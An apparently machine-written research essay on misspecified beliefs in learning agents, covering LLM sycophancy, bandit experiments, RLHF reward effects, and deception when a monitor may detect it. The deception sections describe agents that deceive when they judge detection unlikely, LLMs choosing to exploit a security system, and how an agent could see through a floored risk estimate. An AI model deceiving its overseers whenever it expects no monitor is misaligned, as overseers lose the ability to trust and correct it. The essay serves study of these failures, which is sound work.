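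The chatbot with a single scale switches at the same point. If users approved of fewer than five of the ten corrections, it has seen more votes for agreement than against. So whenever the last ten choices were all the same, the two learners make the same next choice. Both repeat an action that succeeded more than half of the time and abandon one that succeeded less than half of the time. For the single scale, this threshold comes from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to one. For the learner with separate estimates, it comes from the expectation that an untried action succeeds half of the time.

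An experimenter could tell the two learners apart by writing the history instead of letting the model produce it. Suppose a history contains eight agreements, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. Correction has the better approval rate, so a learner with separate estimates corrects the user. On the single scale, six outcomes count for agreement and four against, so the chatbot that uses it agrees. Now suppose users approved of only two of the eight agreements and neither of the two corrections. The learner with separate estimates agrees, since agreement is at least sometimes approved. On the single scale, four outcomes now count for agreement and six against, so the other chatbot corrects the user.

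| Rule | Most replies approved | Most replies disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Single scale | Agree | Correct |
| Separate estimates | Correct | Agree |
| Repeat the most frequent action | Agree | Agree |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Depends on the last entry | Depends on the last entry |

Shuffling the entries would show whether a model follows only the last outcome. Replacing AGREE and CORRECT with arbitrary letters would show whether the words' meanings affect its behavior.

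The experimenter could also ask the model, after ten agreements and no corrections, to predict how often users will approve of a correction. With a single scale, the predicted rate falls as approval of agreement rises, while with separate estimates it stays at one half. A real model's prediction might well fall between these two results, since it is reasonable to guess that someone who enjoys agreement enjoys correction a little less.

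### How language models choose in bandit tasks

Experiments with neutral options give some idea of which rule language models follow. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), the prompt describes a bandit problem and lists the results so far. The model can learn only from this prompt.

A neutral version of the low-reward quadrant gives a very different result from that of Xu and colleagues. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that each yielded gold 25% of the time, with 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. Both the single scale and win-stay, lose-shift predict frequent switching here, but with the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of games, each model chose the same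 planet 80 or more times out of 100.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a learning rule in which each planet's value starts at zero and moves slowly towards the outcomes. A planet that has paid even once then looks better than one that has never paid. An agent that expects nothing from untried options gets stuck far more easily than one that expects them to succeed half of the time, even if it keeps a separate estimate for each. (The rule is itself probably misspecified. Wang and colleagues capped the parameter for how consistently a model picks the better-looking planet, and the best fit was at the cap. At that value, a planet worth 0.25 would beat one worth nothing only 78% of the time, which is much too fickle for the models they tested.)

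The contrast suggests that something about the sycophancy task made models switch more. Xu and colleagues' models were given only ten past steps and a new question each time, and they chose between actions with strong associations. Any of these could explain the difference, and the obvious first test is to repeat the experiment with neutral action labels.

GPT-4o mini does seem to rely heavily on the latest result. It was one of six models tested in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), on four tasks with two options each. When every prompt restated the full history, 82% of its choices matched the option that had paid more in the previous round, 71% matched win-stay, lose-shift, and 61% matched the option with the better average so far. When the history was spread over a chat, win-stay, lose-shift was the best match, at 88%.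 That rule matched only 50% of human choices. However, the experiment also showed the model what the other option would have paid, whereas a chatbot gets no information about how users would have rated a reply it did not give.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) identifies two further habits. Some models repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt, even when it yields little reward. Gemma 2 27B, a larger model, avoided this but chose greedily, taking the best option it had found so far and neglecting the others. Either habit can keep a chatbot agreeing with users after a run of agreement, even if it has no belief about how users' approval of agreement relates to their approval of correction.

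Training on bandit problems does not necessarily help. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning became greedier and permanently abandoned the best option more often than they had before training. In a given run, they chose the best option either nearly always or hardly ever. Xu and colleagues would expect this split from a misspecified agent with two equilibria, but a greedy learner also produces it.

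Newer models that reason at length before answering are better at interpreting evidence than at gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Extended reasoning cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to try, though several matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the evidence.

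A model's stated intention to explore is also a poor guide to whether it explores. In biochemical search tasks, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with two of three measures of how novel their choices were. Giving a model a tool that estimated uncertainty made all three correlations positive. The problem therefore looks more like difficulty carrying out exploration than a missing hypothesis, which would have required a different set of hypotheses to fix.

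### Whether the distinction is missing

Researchers can also look for the distinctions a model makes by examining its activations, the long list of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. If two kinds of reply produce consistently different activations, subtracting one kind's average from the other's gives a direction that separates them.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for agreeing with a true claim, agreeing with a false claim and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so a model that agreed with "18 − 12 = 5" was able to give the right answer.

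In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. In the middle layers, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly. A random example of one kind scored higher than a random example from outside that kind more than 97% of the time. Praise had a separate direction in all layers.

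So this network starts with something like a general signal for agreement and separates it later according to whether the user is right.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the activations to see whether it affected the replies. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the rates of true agreement and praise changed by at most about 1 point. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller effects on false agreement. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the directions still had separate effects but overlapped more. The main data were artificial, and the method finds only distinctions that appear as linear directions, so it could miss others.

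The separation also depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Llama-3.1-8B represented the two more distinctly than Gemma-3-12B did.

These results are evidence that language models can distinguish agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one. They do not directly test Xu and colleagues' assumption, which is about what users approve of. A network could represent a claim as false and still predict that any user who likes agreement will dislike correction.

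Representing the truth is also different from acting on it. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) measured how strongly three models' activations favoured the true answer under a neutral prompt, then tested how well this score predicted whether the models would agree with a mistaken user. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing, at 0.53 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

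Interventions show the same gap. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), strengthening a direction for truthfulness in Gemma-3 improved its answers before and after a user objected, but the model still abandoned correct answers after an objection almost as often. Strengthening a separate direction for resisting pressure made it do so much less often, with little effect on accuracy.

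A policy can behave as though it lacked a distinction that the network represents clearly. The theory assumes that the chatbot uses everything it can represent to choose the best action. Sycophantic language models seem to violate this assumption at least as much as they suffer from having too few hypotheses.

### What training on rewards does

RLHF changes a model's weights, whereas Xu and colleagues' experiment changed only the prompt. The usual training methods are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. They do not first find the best-fitting model of the users and then plan with it.

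For a chatbot with two replies, let $\pi$ be the probability that it agrees, and let $z$ be the number that training adjusts, with $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is a softmax policy, the standard form for a language model's choice of words. Expected approval is $\pi p_S + (1-\pi)p_H$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is

$$\pi(1-\pi)(p_S-p_H).$$

The sign of the slope depends only on which reply earns more approval, not on whether either approval rate is above 50%. If users approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections, the slope is negative whether the chatbot currently agrees 10% or 90% of the time, so training makes correction more likely. The chatbot with a single scale could lock in to flattery at these rates because it inferred the approval of corrections from the ratings of agreements, which the policy gradient does not do.

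*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for GRPO, a widely used training method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper applies the condition to programming with unreliable tests. If correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones, training drives out the incorrect ones, and the tests' unreliability affects only how long this takes. If incorrect programs pass more often, training makes the model worse.

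Rad and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to write Python with artificially noisy tests, and its accuracy rose or fell as their condition predicted. A test that passes 80% of correct programs and 60% of incorrect ones would meet their condition, but a learner with a single scale could get stuck on incorrect programs. Training a model with those rates would be a good way to compare the two theories.

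Policy gradients can still come close to a trap. When $\pi$ is near 0 or 1, the slope is tiny and the probability of agreeing changes little with $z$. A chatbot that agrees 99% of the time therefore moves towards correction about 640 times more slowly than one that agrees half of the time. If training samples eight replies per prompt, only about 8% of the groups contain a correction, and the rest provide no information about which kind of reply users prefer. A chatbot that never corrects anyone never gets this information, so it cannot learn to correct users. Exploration solves this problem, as it does for the gambler who neglects a slot machine.

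Chance also affects the result, because training follows noisy estimates of the slope. In the simplest version of training, every approved reply becomes more likely, so if the steps are large, an early chance run of approved agreements could push the chatbot close to always agreeing.

Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result of such training is each reply's starting probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model starts out agreeing 90% of the time, and the rewards are the average approval rates, 0.6 for agreeing and 0.8 for disagreeing. With $\beta = 5$, training lowers the rate of agreement only to 77%, so the model is still mostly sycophantic. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the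 sycophancy they measured predated preference training.

Stronger optimisation can be less safe, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to replies with unusually high rewards. Suppose corrections all score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing replies have the lower average, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces agreement, but training with $\beta = 1$ increases it because the few replies that score 5 dominate.

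A real network also shares its weights across prompts, so a change that helps in one conversation affects others. In the earlier example, some users make factual claims and others show the chatbot their poems. If the approval rates are as before, 60% of users are poets, and the policy treats both groups the same way, then being agreeable earns 70% approval on average and being critical earns 68%. A policy gradient therefore favours agreeing with false claims, even though the people who make them prefer correction. This happens with accurate rewards and training that works as it should, because the policy doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

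### Merging in the reward model, the data or the raters

Even if training follows the reward faithfully, the reward itself could introduce a merged concept. Suppose a reward model scores agreement with a single number, regardless of whether the user is right. Suppose also that users are right in 80% of the comparisons, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 90% of the time when the user is right but only 30% when the user is wrong.

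The agreeing reply wins 78% of comparisons overall, so the best-fitting reward model always scores agreement higher. Training then teaches the language model to agree with false claims, even though raters preferred correction in 70% of those cases. More comparisons of the same kind will not change this. Adding examples of mistaken users would reverse the scores once they made up over two thirds of the data, but the reward model would then favour contradicting users who are right.

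Here the merged concept causes the harm that Xu and colleagues describe, even without a feedback loop or biased raters. Real reward models are less crude, since the ones tested in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* scored accuracy higher than agreement on most prompts. But they could still merge situations that differ in subtler ways. In the same tests, agreement scored higher than accuracy slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer ("Are you sure?") than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The results were similar across reward model designs.

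*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) places the merging earlier, in the comparisons. A rater choosing the better of two replies reduces many judgments to one bit, and agreement tends to correlate with perceived quality. On this view, no amount of preference data can fix the problem, which seems too strong. If raters choose the correction when a user is wrong and the agreeing reply when the user is right, their choices distinguish agreement from quality, and a flexible enough reward model can learn the difference. The argument holds for claims that raters cannot check, because the more agreeable reply may look better to them.

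The remaining possible explanation is raters' own preferences. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 analysis made this the leading explanation, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a slight and uneven preference, which weakens it.

How sycophantic a model becomes may depend a good deal on who rates its replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues distinguish raters who like to see a user supported from raters who share the user's mistake. People who rate replies to their own questions are especially likely to share the mistake, since it is their own. The researchers therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by other people. They have not tested this, but a test would require little more than having a second group of people rate the same replies.

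OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who were rating answers to their own questions. OpenAI's explanation for the resulting sycophancy is that these ratings weakened the reward signal that had been holding it in check. This could happen without the model having any false belief. Suppose, for illustration, that the older signal scored correcting the user 0.1 higher than agreeing, and the ratings scored agreeing 0.2 higher than correcting. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, agreeing earns more once the ratings have over a third of the weight. A small change in the weights near that point would reverse the direction of training, and the model could become sycophantic while learning correctly which answers earn more reward.

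## Deception when the agent cannot represent the true risk

A chatbot that flatters the wrong user risks only a thumbs-down. Xu and colleagues built a second model for deception that risks heavy punishment, as when a trader hides a loss from an employer. The agent in this model knows exactly what each outcome is worth and can be wrong only about the probability of getting caught.

### The critical risk

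The agent chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty always pays $V_H$. Deception pays a larger amount, $V_S$, if it succeeds, and a smaller amount, $V_F$, if a monitor detects it. An agent that puts the probability of detection at $\theta$ expects deception to pay

$$(1-\theta)V_S + \theta V_F.$$

This falls as $\theta$ rises, and it equals $V_H$ when $\theta$ is

$$\theta_c = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}.$$

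The agent prefers deception when the risk of detection is below this critical risk, and honesty when it is above. In Xu and colleagues' example, the reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for detected deception, so the critical risk is 90/200, or 0.45. The average reward for deception is 40 at a risk of 0.3 and −20 at a risk of 0.6.

The agent's model class contains only values of the detection risk $\theta$ within some range. Each time the agent deceives, it sees whether the monitor detected it. After many deceptions, its best-fit hypothesis is the true risk if that lies in the range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range. The agent learns nothing about detection when it is honest, so an agent that is always honest can go on believing that $\theta$ is any value in the range.

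### Three ranges of belief

Suppose the true risk is 0.8. Deception then loses 60 on average, and honesty is clearly better.

| Agent | Possible beliefs about the risk | Best fit after many deceptions | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | Always deceives |
| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | Becomes honest, if it remembers everything |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | Always honest |

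The overconfident agent assumes that the monitor catches at most 10% of deceptions, but the monitor catches about 80%. This evidence can only raise the agent's estimate to 10%, and at that estimate deception still seems to be worth 80. The agent would be honest only if it believed the risk was higher than it can represent.

A larger penalty could help if the agent knew about it, but a better monitor would not. If the penalty for detection were more than 800 instead of 100, the critical risk would fall below 0.1 and into the agent's range, and the agent would eventually stop deceiving. In Xu and colleagues' model, the penalty helps set the critical risk, so deception depends on both the penalty and the agent's belief space, although they write that the belief space governs deception rather than the size of the penalties.

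The pessimistic agent never deceives, and it would stay honest even if someone switched the monitor off.

### Misspecified beliefs and untested ones

If the true risk is only 0.2, deception earns more expected reward than honesty. But a conflicted agent that starts out expecting detection will never deceive, so it never discovers that the monitor is weak. Like the gambler who gave up on the better slot machine, it could represent the truth but doesn't collect the data to learn it. The overconfident agent facing a risk of 0.8 has the opposite problem, since no amount of data can teach it a risk it cannot represent.

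Xu and colleagues remark that whether the agent's range contains the true risk is irrelevant once that risk exceeds the critical risk. This is right for the conflicted and pessimistic agents. For example, a conflicted agent facing a risk of 0.8 is misspecified, but its best fit of 0.6 leads it to the same choice as the true value would. But the overconfident agent is always misspecified in this case, because its whole range lies below the critical risk. In this model, therefore, only a misspecified agent can be permanently deceived in a way that harms itself.

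Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes uncertainty about which of a decision maker's models is right, which economists call ambiguity, from uncertainty about whether any of them is right. The overconfident agent may wonder whether the risk is 2% or 8%, but it never considers 80%.

### Why the conflicted agent stops

Xu and colleagues describe the conflicted agent's honesty as brittle, because deception remains rationalizable for it even when the true risk exceeds the critical risk. But a Bayesian agent that remembers everything will deceive only a finite number of times.

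Suppose the agent deceived infinitely often. Each deception would be detected independently with the same probability, so by Berk's theorem the agent's belief would concentrate on the best-fitting risk, which is either the true risk or the top of the agent's range. Both are above the critical risk, so the agent would eventually prefer honesty. It would then see no new evidence about detection, so its belief would not change and it would never deceive again, which contradicts the assumption.

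The agent may stop deceiving after only two attempts. If it starts with a uniform prior between 0.1 and 0.6, it estimates the risk of detection at 0.35, and deception looks worth 30. One detection raises the estimate to 0.41. A second raises it to 0.452, and deception then looks worth 9.65, slightly less than the 10 from honesty. If the true risk is 0.8, there is a 64% chance that both attempts are detected and the agent stops for good.

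Deception is still rationalizable, because while the agent is honest, every belief in its range, including 0.1, fits the data equally well. But rationalizability is only a necessary condition for behavior to last and does not guarantee that it will.

The proof requires a prior that puts some weight near the best fit and an agent that always takes the action it thinks best. The result would not hold if the agent explored, because deception is the only way to explore in this model.

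### The security game

Xu and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a language model chose between EXPLOIT, an attempt to bypass a security system, and REPORT, the safe action. The payoffs were those of the example. They set the range of beliefs with three system prompts:

- The overconfident prompt described a "Red Team hacker", someone who attacks systems to test them, who puts the risk of getting caught below 10%.
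- The conflicted prompt described an uncertain decision-maker who uses the observed frequency of detection, clipped to between 0.10 and 0.60.
- The pessimistic prompt described a cautious security researcher who puts the risk above 90%.

They ran each prompt ten times at each of 11 true risk levels from 0 to 1, with 50 steps per run. The six language models and the in-prompt learning method were the same as in the sycophancy experiment, so each model saw only its last ten steps. They measured deception as the share of exploits in the last 20 steps.

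All six models behaved similarly. With the overconfident prompt, they exploited nearly every time, even when detection was certain. With the pessimistic prompt, they hardly ever exploited, even when there was no risk. With the conflicted prompt, the rate of exploits fell as the true risk rose, but often stayed above zero when the risk exceeded 0.45. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour had become completely decoupled from the objective risk, but this describes only the results for the overconfident and pessimistic prompts.

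### Obedience

The overconfident and pessimistic results may only show that the models followed instructions, since a model could produce both without weighing any risks. The overconfident prompt says that the agent will "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt includes the sentence "Safety is your highest priority", which expresses a value, not a belief about risk.

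Instructions have a large effect on deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 18 models played agents dealing with customers. They lied in about a quarter of the relevant rounds when not instructed to deceive, and in about 69% when instructed to.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares this situation to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Shkolnikov applies this criticism to a well-known experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager, because both the role and the objective came from the prompt. The security game is open to the same criticism. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve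 an objective. It is unclear whom an exploit in the security game deceives, since a red-team hacker's job is to exploit weaknesses.

Xu and colleagues could reply that a prompt is their way of restricting beliefs, and that it works because the models obey it. The experiment would then show that models act on a belief stated in the prompt. But because the overconfident prompt all but rules out correction, the experiment would not show that evidence fails to correct a restricted belief.

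Changing the payoffs would be a better test. If a successful exploit earned a reward of 10,000, exploiting would be worth 405 on average even at a 95% risk of detection, far more than the 10 for reporting. A model that used the pessimistic prompt's risk estimate to weigh its options should then switch to exploiting, while one that was following the sentence about safety should keep reporting.

### Forgetting

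The conflicted prompt leaves the models something to learn, but a model that followed it exactly would make the same choices as one that used the raw frequency. This is because clipping an estimate to between 0.10 and 0.60 never moves it across 0.45.

The main difference between these models and the agent in the proof is their ten-step memory. Suppose detection is certain, and that a model with no exploits in its memory uses a risk estimate of 0.35, the middle of its range. It exploits at step 1, gets caught, and reports for the next ten steps. By step 12 the failure has dropped out of its memory, so it exploits again, and then again at steps 23, 34 and 45. This gives a deception rate of 10% over the last 20 steps. With a full memory, the model would have stopped after the first attempt. At a true risk of 0.8, the same rule gives a long-run rate of about 12%.

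Forgetting could explain at least part of what Xu and colleagues interpret as brittle alignment. Repeating the runs with all 50 steps in the prompt would show how much of the effect is due to forgetting. Outside the experiment, too, an agent with limited memory can turn a few early deceptions into a permanent habit.

### Building agents that cannot be optimistic

Xu and colleagues propose to make agents pessimistic on purpose. They call this subjective model engineering, which means restricting an agent's model class so that no belief it can hold would justify an unsafe action. In the detection model, the lowest risk the agent can believe in must be above the critical risk. They suggest three ways of doing this:

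- Split the agent into modules, with a risk assessor that cannot output a probability below a fixed floor and a planner that uses its estimates.
- Add many more examples of failure, ambiguity and caution to the pretraining data, so that the model starts out with almost no weight on optimistic beliefs.
- Find the circuits in the network that encode the probability of detection, and remove them or clamp their values.

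They have tested none of the three, since their experiment relied on prompts.

The best argument for the proposal is that it prevents the first deception. An agent with a correct model class may have to deceive, and get caught, before it learns that deception isn't worth the risk. The conflicted agent with the uniform prior attempts deception at least twice, while a pessimistic agent never does. Even one attempt could be disastrous if the agent runs something important. The pessimistic agent also stays honest where the designers cannot improve weak monitoring. Its pessimism persists because an honest agent never produces the evidence that would show the risk to be low.

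### Objections to built-in pessimism

The critical risk rises with the prize for successful deception. If the prize is 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk rises from 0.45 to 990/1,100, or 0.90. An agent that cannot believe the risk is below 0.6 is honest for the smaller prize but might deceive for the larger one. Raising this floor to 0.99 guarantees honesty only for prizes up to 10,900, and any floor below 1 fails if the prize is large enough. To choose a high enough floor, the designers would need to know the largest prize the agent could ever encounter.

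The stakes do seem to affect how language models behave. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested models in several games and found that every model broke anywhere from almost none to almost all of its commitments, depending on the game. The models' beliefs may also have differed between games, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed priors alone determine whether a model is safe.

A second objection is that the designers are deliberately giving the agent a false belief, which it may use for other purposes. Suppose someone asks the agent to evaluate a monitoring system that catches 10% of intruders. If the agent cannot believe in a rate below 90%, it will report that the system works well. If the records show ten undetected intrusions in a row, it may decide that the records are unreliable, much as the overconfident worker blamed the return on effort.

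A capable agent might also overcome the restriction by learning. Esponda and Pouzo's framework assumes that evidence never makes an agent reject its whole model class. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) drops this assumption and studies agents that switch to another model when it fits the data better, as economists do when they add a variable to a regression. Such an agent could stop being overconfident after being detected in 80 of 100 attempts. A pessimistic agent gets no such evidence from its own honest behaviour, but it may get some from logs, incident reports or other agents.

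This can happen with each of the three implementations. If the risk assessor reports a true risk of $p$ as $(1+p)/2$, so that every report falls between 0.5 and 1, a planner that learns from outcomes can work out that a reported 0.55 means a true risk of 0.1. Pretraining can make optimistic beliefs unlikely but not impossible. If an agent assigns a probability of one in a million to a risk of 0.1 and the rest to a risk of 0.9, learning of seven undetected deceptions in a row is enough to make deception look worthwhile. Removing a circuit could be more permanent, but only if the network has no other way to represent the same quantity.

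An agent could estimate the risk correctly but use a higher number when it decides whether to deceive, just as people who handle guns treat every gun as loaded without believing that every gun is. This avoids the false belief, but it amounts to changing the agent's goals. At a true risk of 0.2, deception is worth 60, but an agent that uses 0.9 values it at −80. Subtracting 140 from the value of deception would lead to the same choice.

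An agent that is honest only because it expects to get caught has a reason to deceive once it learns that nobody is watching. If deceiving lowered the agent's own payoff by more than 90, whether or not anyone found out, it would stay honest in the original example even if it were certain of escaping detection. A large enough prize would still outweigh any fixed loss, but the agent's honesty would not depend on a false belief or on the monitor. However, developers do not yet have a reliable way to make a language model value honesty like this, which is much of the appeal of restricting its beliefs instead.

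## States the agent cannot tell apart

The chatbot and the deceiving agent faced the same choice every time, and their actions affected only what they learned. In many tasks, an agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next. Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Two states are aliased if the agent's representation treats them as the same. The agent must then use one description for both. The best-fitting description depends on how often the agent visits each state, which depends on how it behaves.

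### An example with two states

Suppose an agent installs software updates and can either proceed at once or check first. In state A, the update is safe, and proceeding gives a reward of 1. In state B, the update conflicts with something already installed, and proceeding gives a reward of −20. Checking gives a reward of 0 in both states because the delay cancels out the benefit of the update. The agent cannot tell A from B. The next state is B with probability 2% after a check and 10% after proceeding, because unchecked updates leave conflicts behind.

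If B makes up a share $b$ of the states in which the agent proceeds, proceeding pays on average

$$(1-b) - 20b = 1 - 21b,$$

which is positive only if $b$ is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

An agent that checks almost every update but occasionally tries proceeding finds that proceeding earns an average reward of 0.58. If its developers retrain it on its latest data, it starts to proceed every time. B then rises to 10% of visits, the average reward for proceeding falls to −1.1, and the next round of retraining sends the agent back to checking. Proceeding soon looks good again in the occasional trials, and the agent keeps alternating. Each estimate is accurate for the data behind it, so longer phases would only make the agent more confident in it. The agent's mistake is to assume that proceeding has a single average reward, regardless of what the agent does the rest of the time.

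| Policy | Average reward per update |
|---|---|
| Always proceed | −1.10 |
| Alternate between long phases of each | −0.55 |
| Always check | 0 |
| Proceed at random 17% of the time | 0.05 |
| Proceed after every check, check after every proceed | 0.29 |
| Proceed in A, check in B | 0.91 |

An agent that could tell the merged states apart would earn 0.91. This omission is harmful by the earlier criterion because the states have different best actions.

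### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses an action based only on the current observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that if just two states give the same observation, such an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of $R$ in the first state and moves the agent to the second, and the other action gives $R$ in the second state and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

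Suppose $R = 1$ and the discount factor is 0.9, so each reward counts for 10% less than one a step earlier. An agent that sees the state earns a total of 10. One that always takes the same action earns −8 at best, because it soon gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0 on average, and one that strictly alternates the two actions earns at least 8. These differences grow in proportion to $R$, so they have no upper limit.

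When an agent can see the state, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If some states look the same to the agent (aliasing), a randomized policy can outperform every deterministic memoryless policy. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs.

Singh and colleagues also studied Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps a running score for each action in each state. With visible states, Q-learning finds the correct scores whichever policy gathers the data, provided that the agent keeps trying every action. With aliased states it still converges if the data come from one fixed policy that tries everything, and if every state keeps recurring. But the reward part of the score for action $a$ is now

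$$\sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X, a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $P^\pi(s \mid X,a)$ is how often the hidden state is $s$ when the data-gathering policy $\pi$ observes $X$ and takes $a$. In the software example, suppose the agent gathers data by choosing at random. If it proceeds 10% of the time, Q-learning scores proceeding 0.41 higher than checking. If it proceeds half of the time, Q-learning scores proceeding 0.26 lower. The same algorithm recommends opposite actions, although it has unlimited data on both. An agent therefore doesn't need an explicit world model to suffer from an omitted distinction.

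The worst cases for memoryless policies may be unusual. In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with memory on 60% of the test problems.

Memory can also help the agent tell some of the merged states apart. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that an agent with a finite memory is equivalent to a memoryless agent whose state includes the contents of that memory. In the software example, remembering the last action is enough to earn 0.29. More memory would not help, because nothing else in the past is evidence about whether the next update is safe. An agent may also fail to learn to use the memory it has. *The act of remembering* (2020) shows that an algorithm that improves its policy step by step can get stuck on a poor policy even when its memory is large enough for the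 best one.

### Equilibrium when actions change the state

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends Berk–Nash equilibrium to environments with changing states. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's behaviour is optimal under the hypothesis that best fits the data that behaviour produces. The extended equilibrium consists of a strategy and a long-run distribution of visits to states and actions. The strategy must produce that distribution in the true environment, and the fit of each hypothesis is averaged over those visits.

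The agent that installs updates fits this framework if it can recall its last action but its model treats that action as irrelevant. If it proceeds at random 34.5% of the time, B makes up 1/21 of its visits and proceeding looks as good as checking. This is an equilibrium, and its reward is zero. Proceeding half as often would yield a reward of 0.05, but the agent would then see a positive average reward, which would lead it to proceed more often.

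Always checking is also an equilibrium if the agent believes that proceeding loses money and never tries it. Esponda and Pouzo rule out such cases by requiring an equilibrium to persist under small amounts of experimentation. Only the mixed equilibrium meets this requirement.

In one example, a monopolist chooses between a high and a low price. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but the monopolist believes that past sales make no difference. Depending on the demand pattern, it may charge too much or too little. It can charge too much because it overlooks the future sales lost by setting a high price, and too little because it also overlooks that a high price works relatively well just after a sale. Knowing what an agent's model leaves out is therefore not always enough to predict the direction of its mistakes.

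In another example, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs happen when jobs are scarce. Half of all months are good, with no layoffs and a 60% chance of an offer for anyone out of work. The other half are bad, with a 20% chance of being laid off and a 20% chance of an offer. The worker's chance of a new offer is therefore 20% in the month she is laid off, but averages 40% in later months without work. Her model has one rate for both, so her estimate falls between 20% and 40%, and she accepts wages that are too low. A choosier worker would spend more months out of work by choice and get a more accurate estimate.

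Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the class of hypotheses meets conditions like those for repeated choices. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to continuous quantities such as wages and incomes. Neither result guarantees that an agent's behaviour will settle down. The retrained agent with the software updates never settles down, because it discards its old data.

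As with repeated choices, if the agent cares little enough about the future, its behaviour can settle only on an equilibrium. For a patient agent, Esponda and Pouzo's proof also requires that the agent expect to learn nothing more from any action. This is because beliefs are held fixed in an equilibrium, and a planner with fixed beliefs can overlook what it will learn from its actions.

In a simplified version of their illustration, an investor thinks two theories are equally likely. It can take a safe 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 to enter one of two rooms. Each room offers the same safe 2/3 or a bet on one of the theories, a different one in each room, that pays 3 if that theory is true and nothing otherwise. The investor always enters the room whose bet is on the false theory. A planner that holds its belief at one half values the bet at 1.5 and pays to enter. An investor that updates its beliefs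 foresees that it will learn from the room that the bet is worthless, so it takes the safe 2/3 at once. That choice can last, although it is not an equilibrium for a patient agent.

### Why the best predictor may not act best

Developers usually choose the world model that best predicts the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) showed that when no model in the class matches the real environment, the one that predicts best may lead to poor actions, even with unlimited data and computation.

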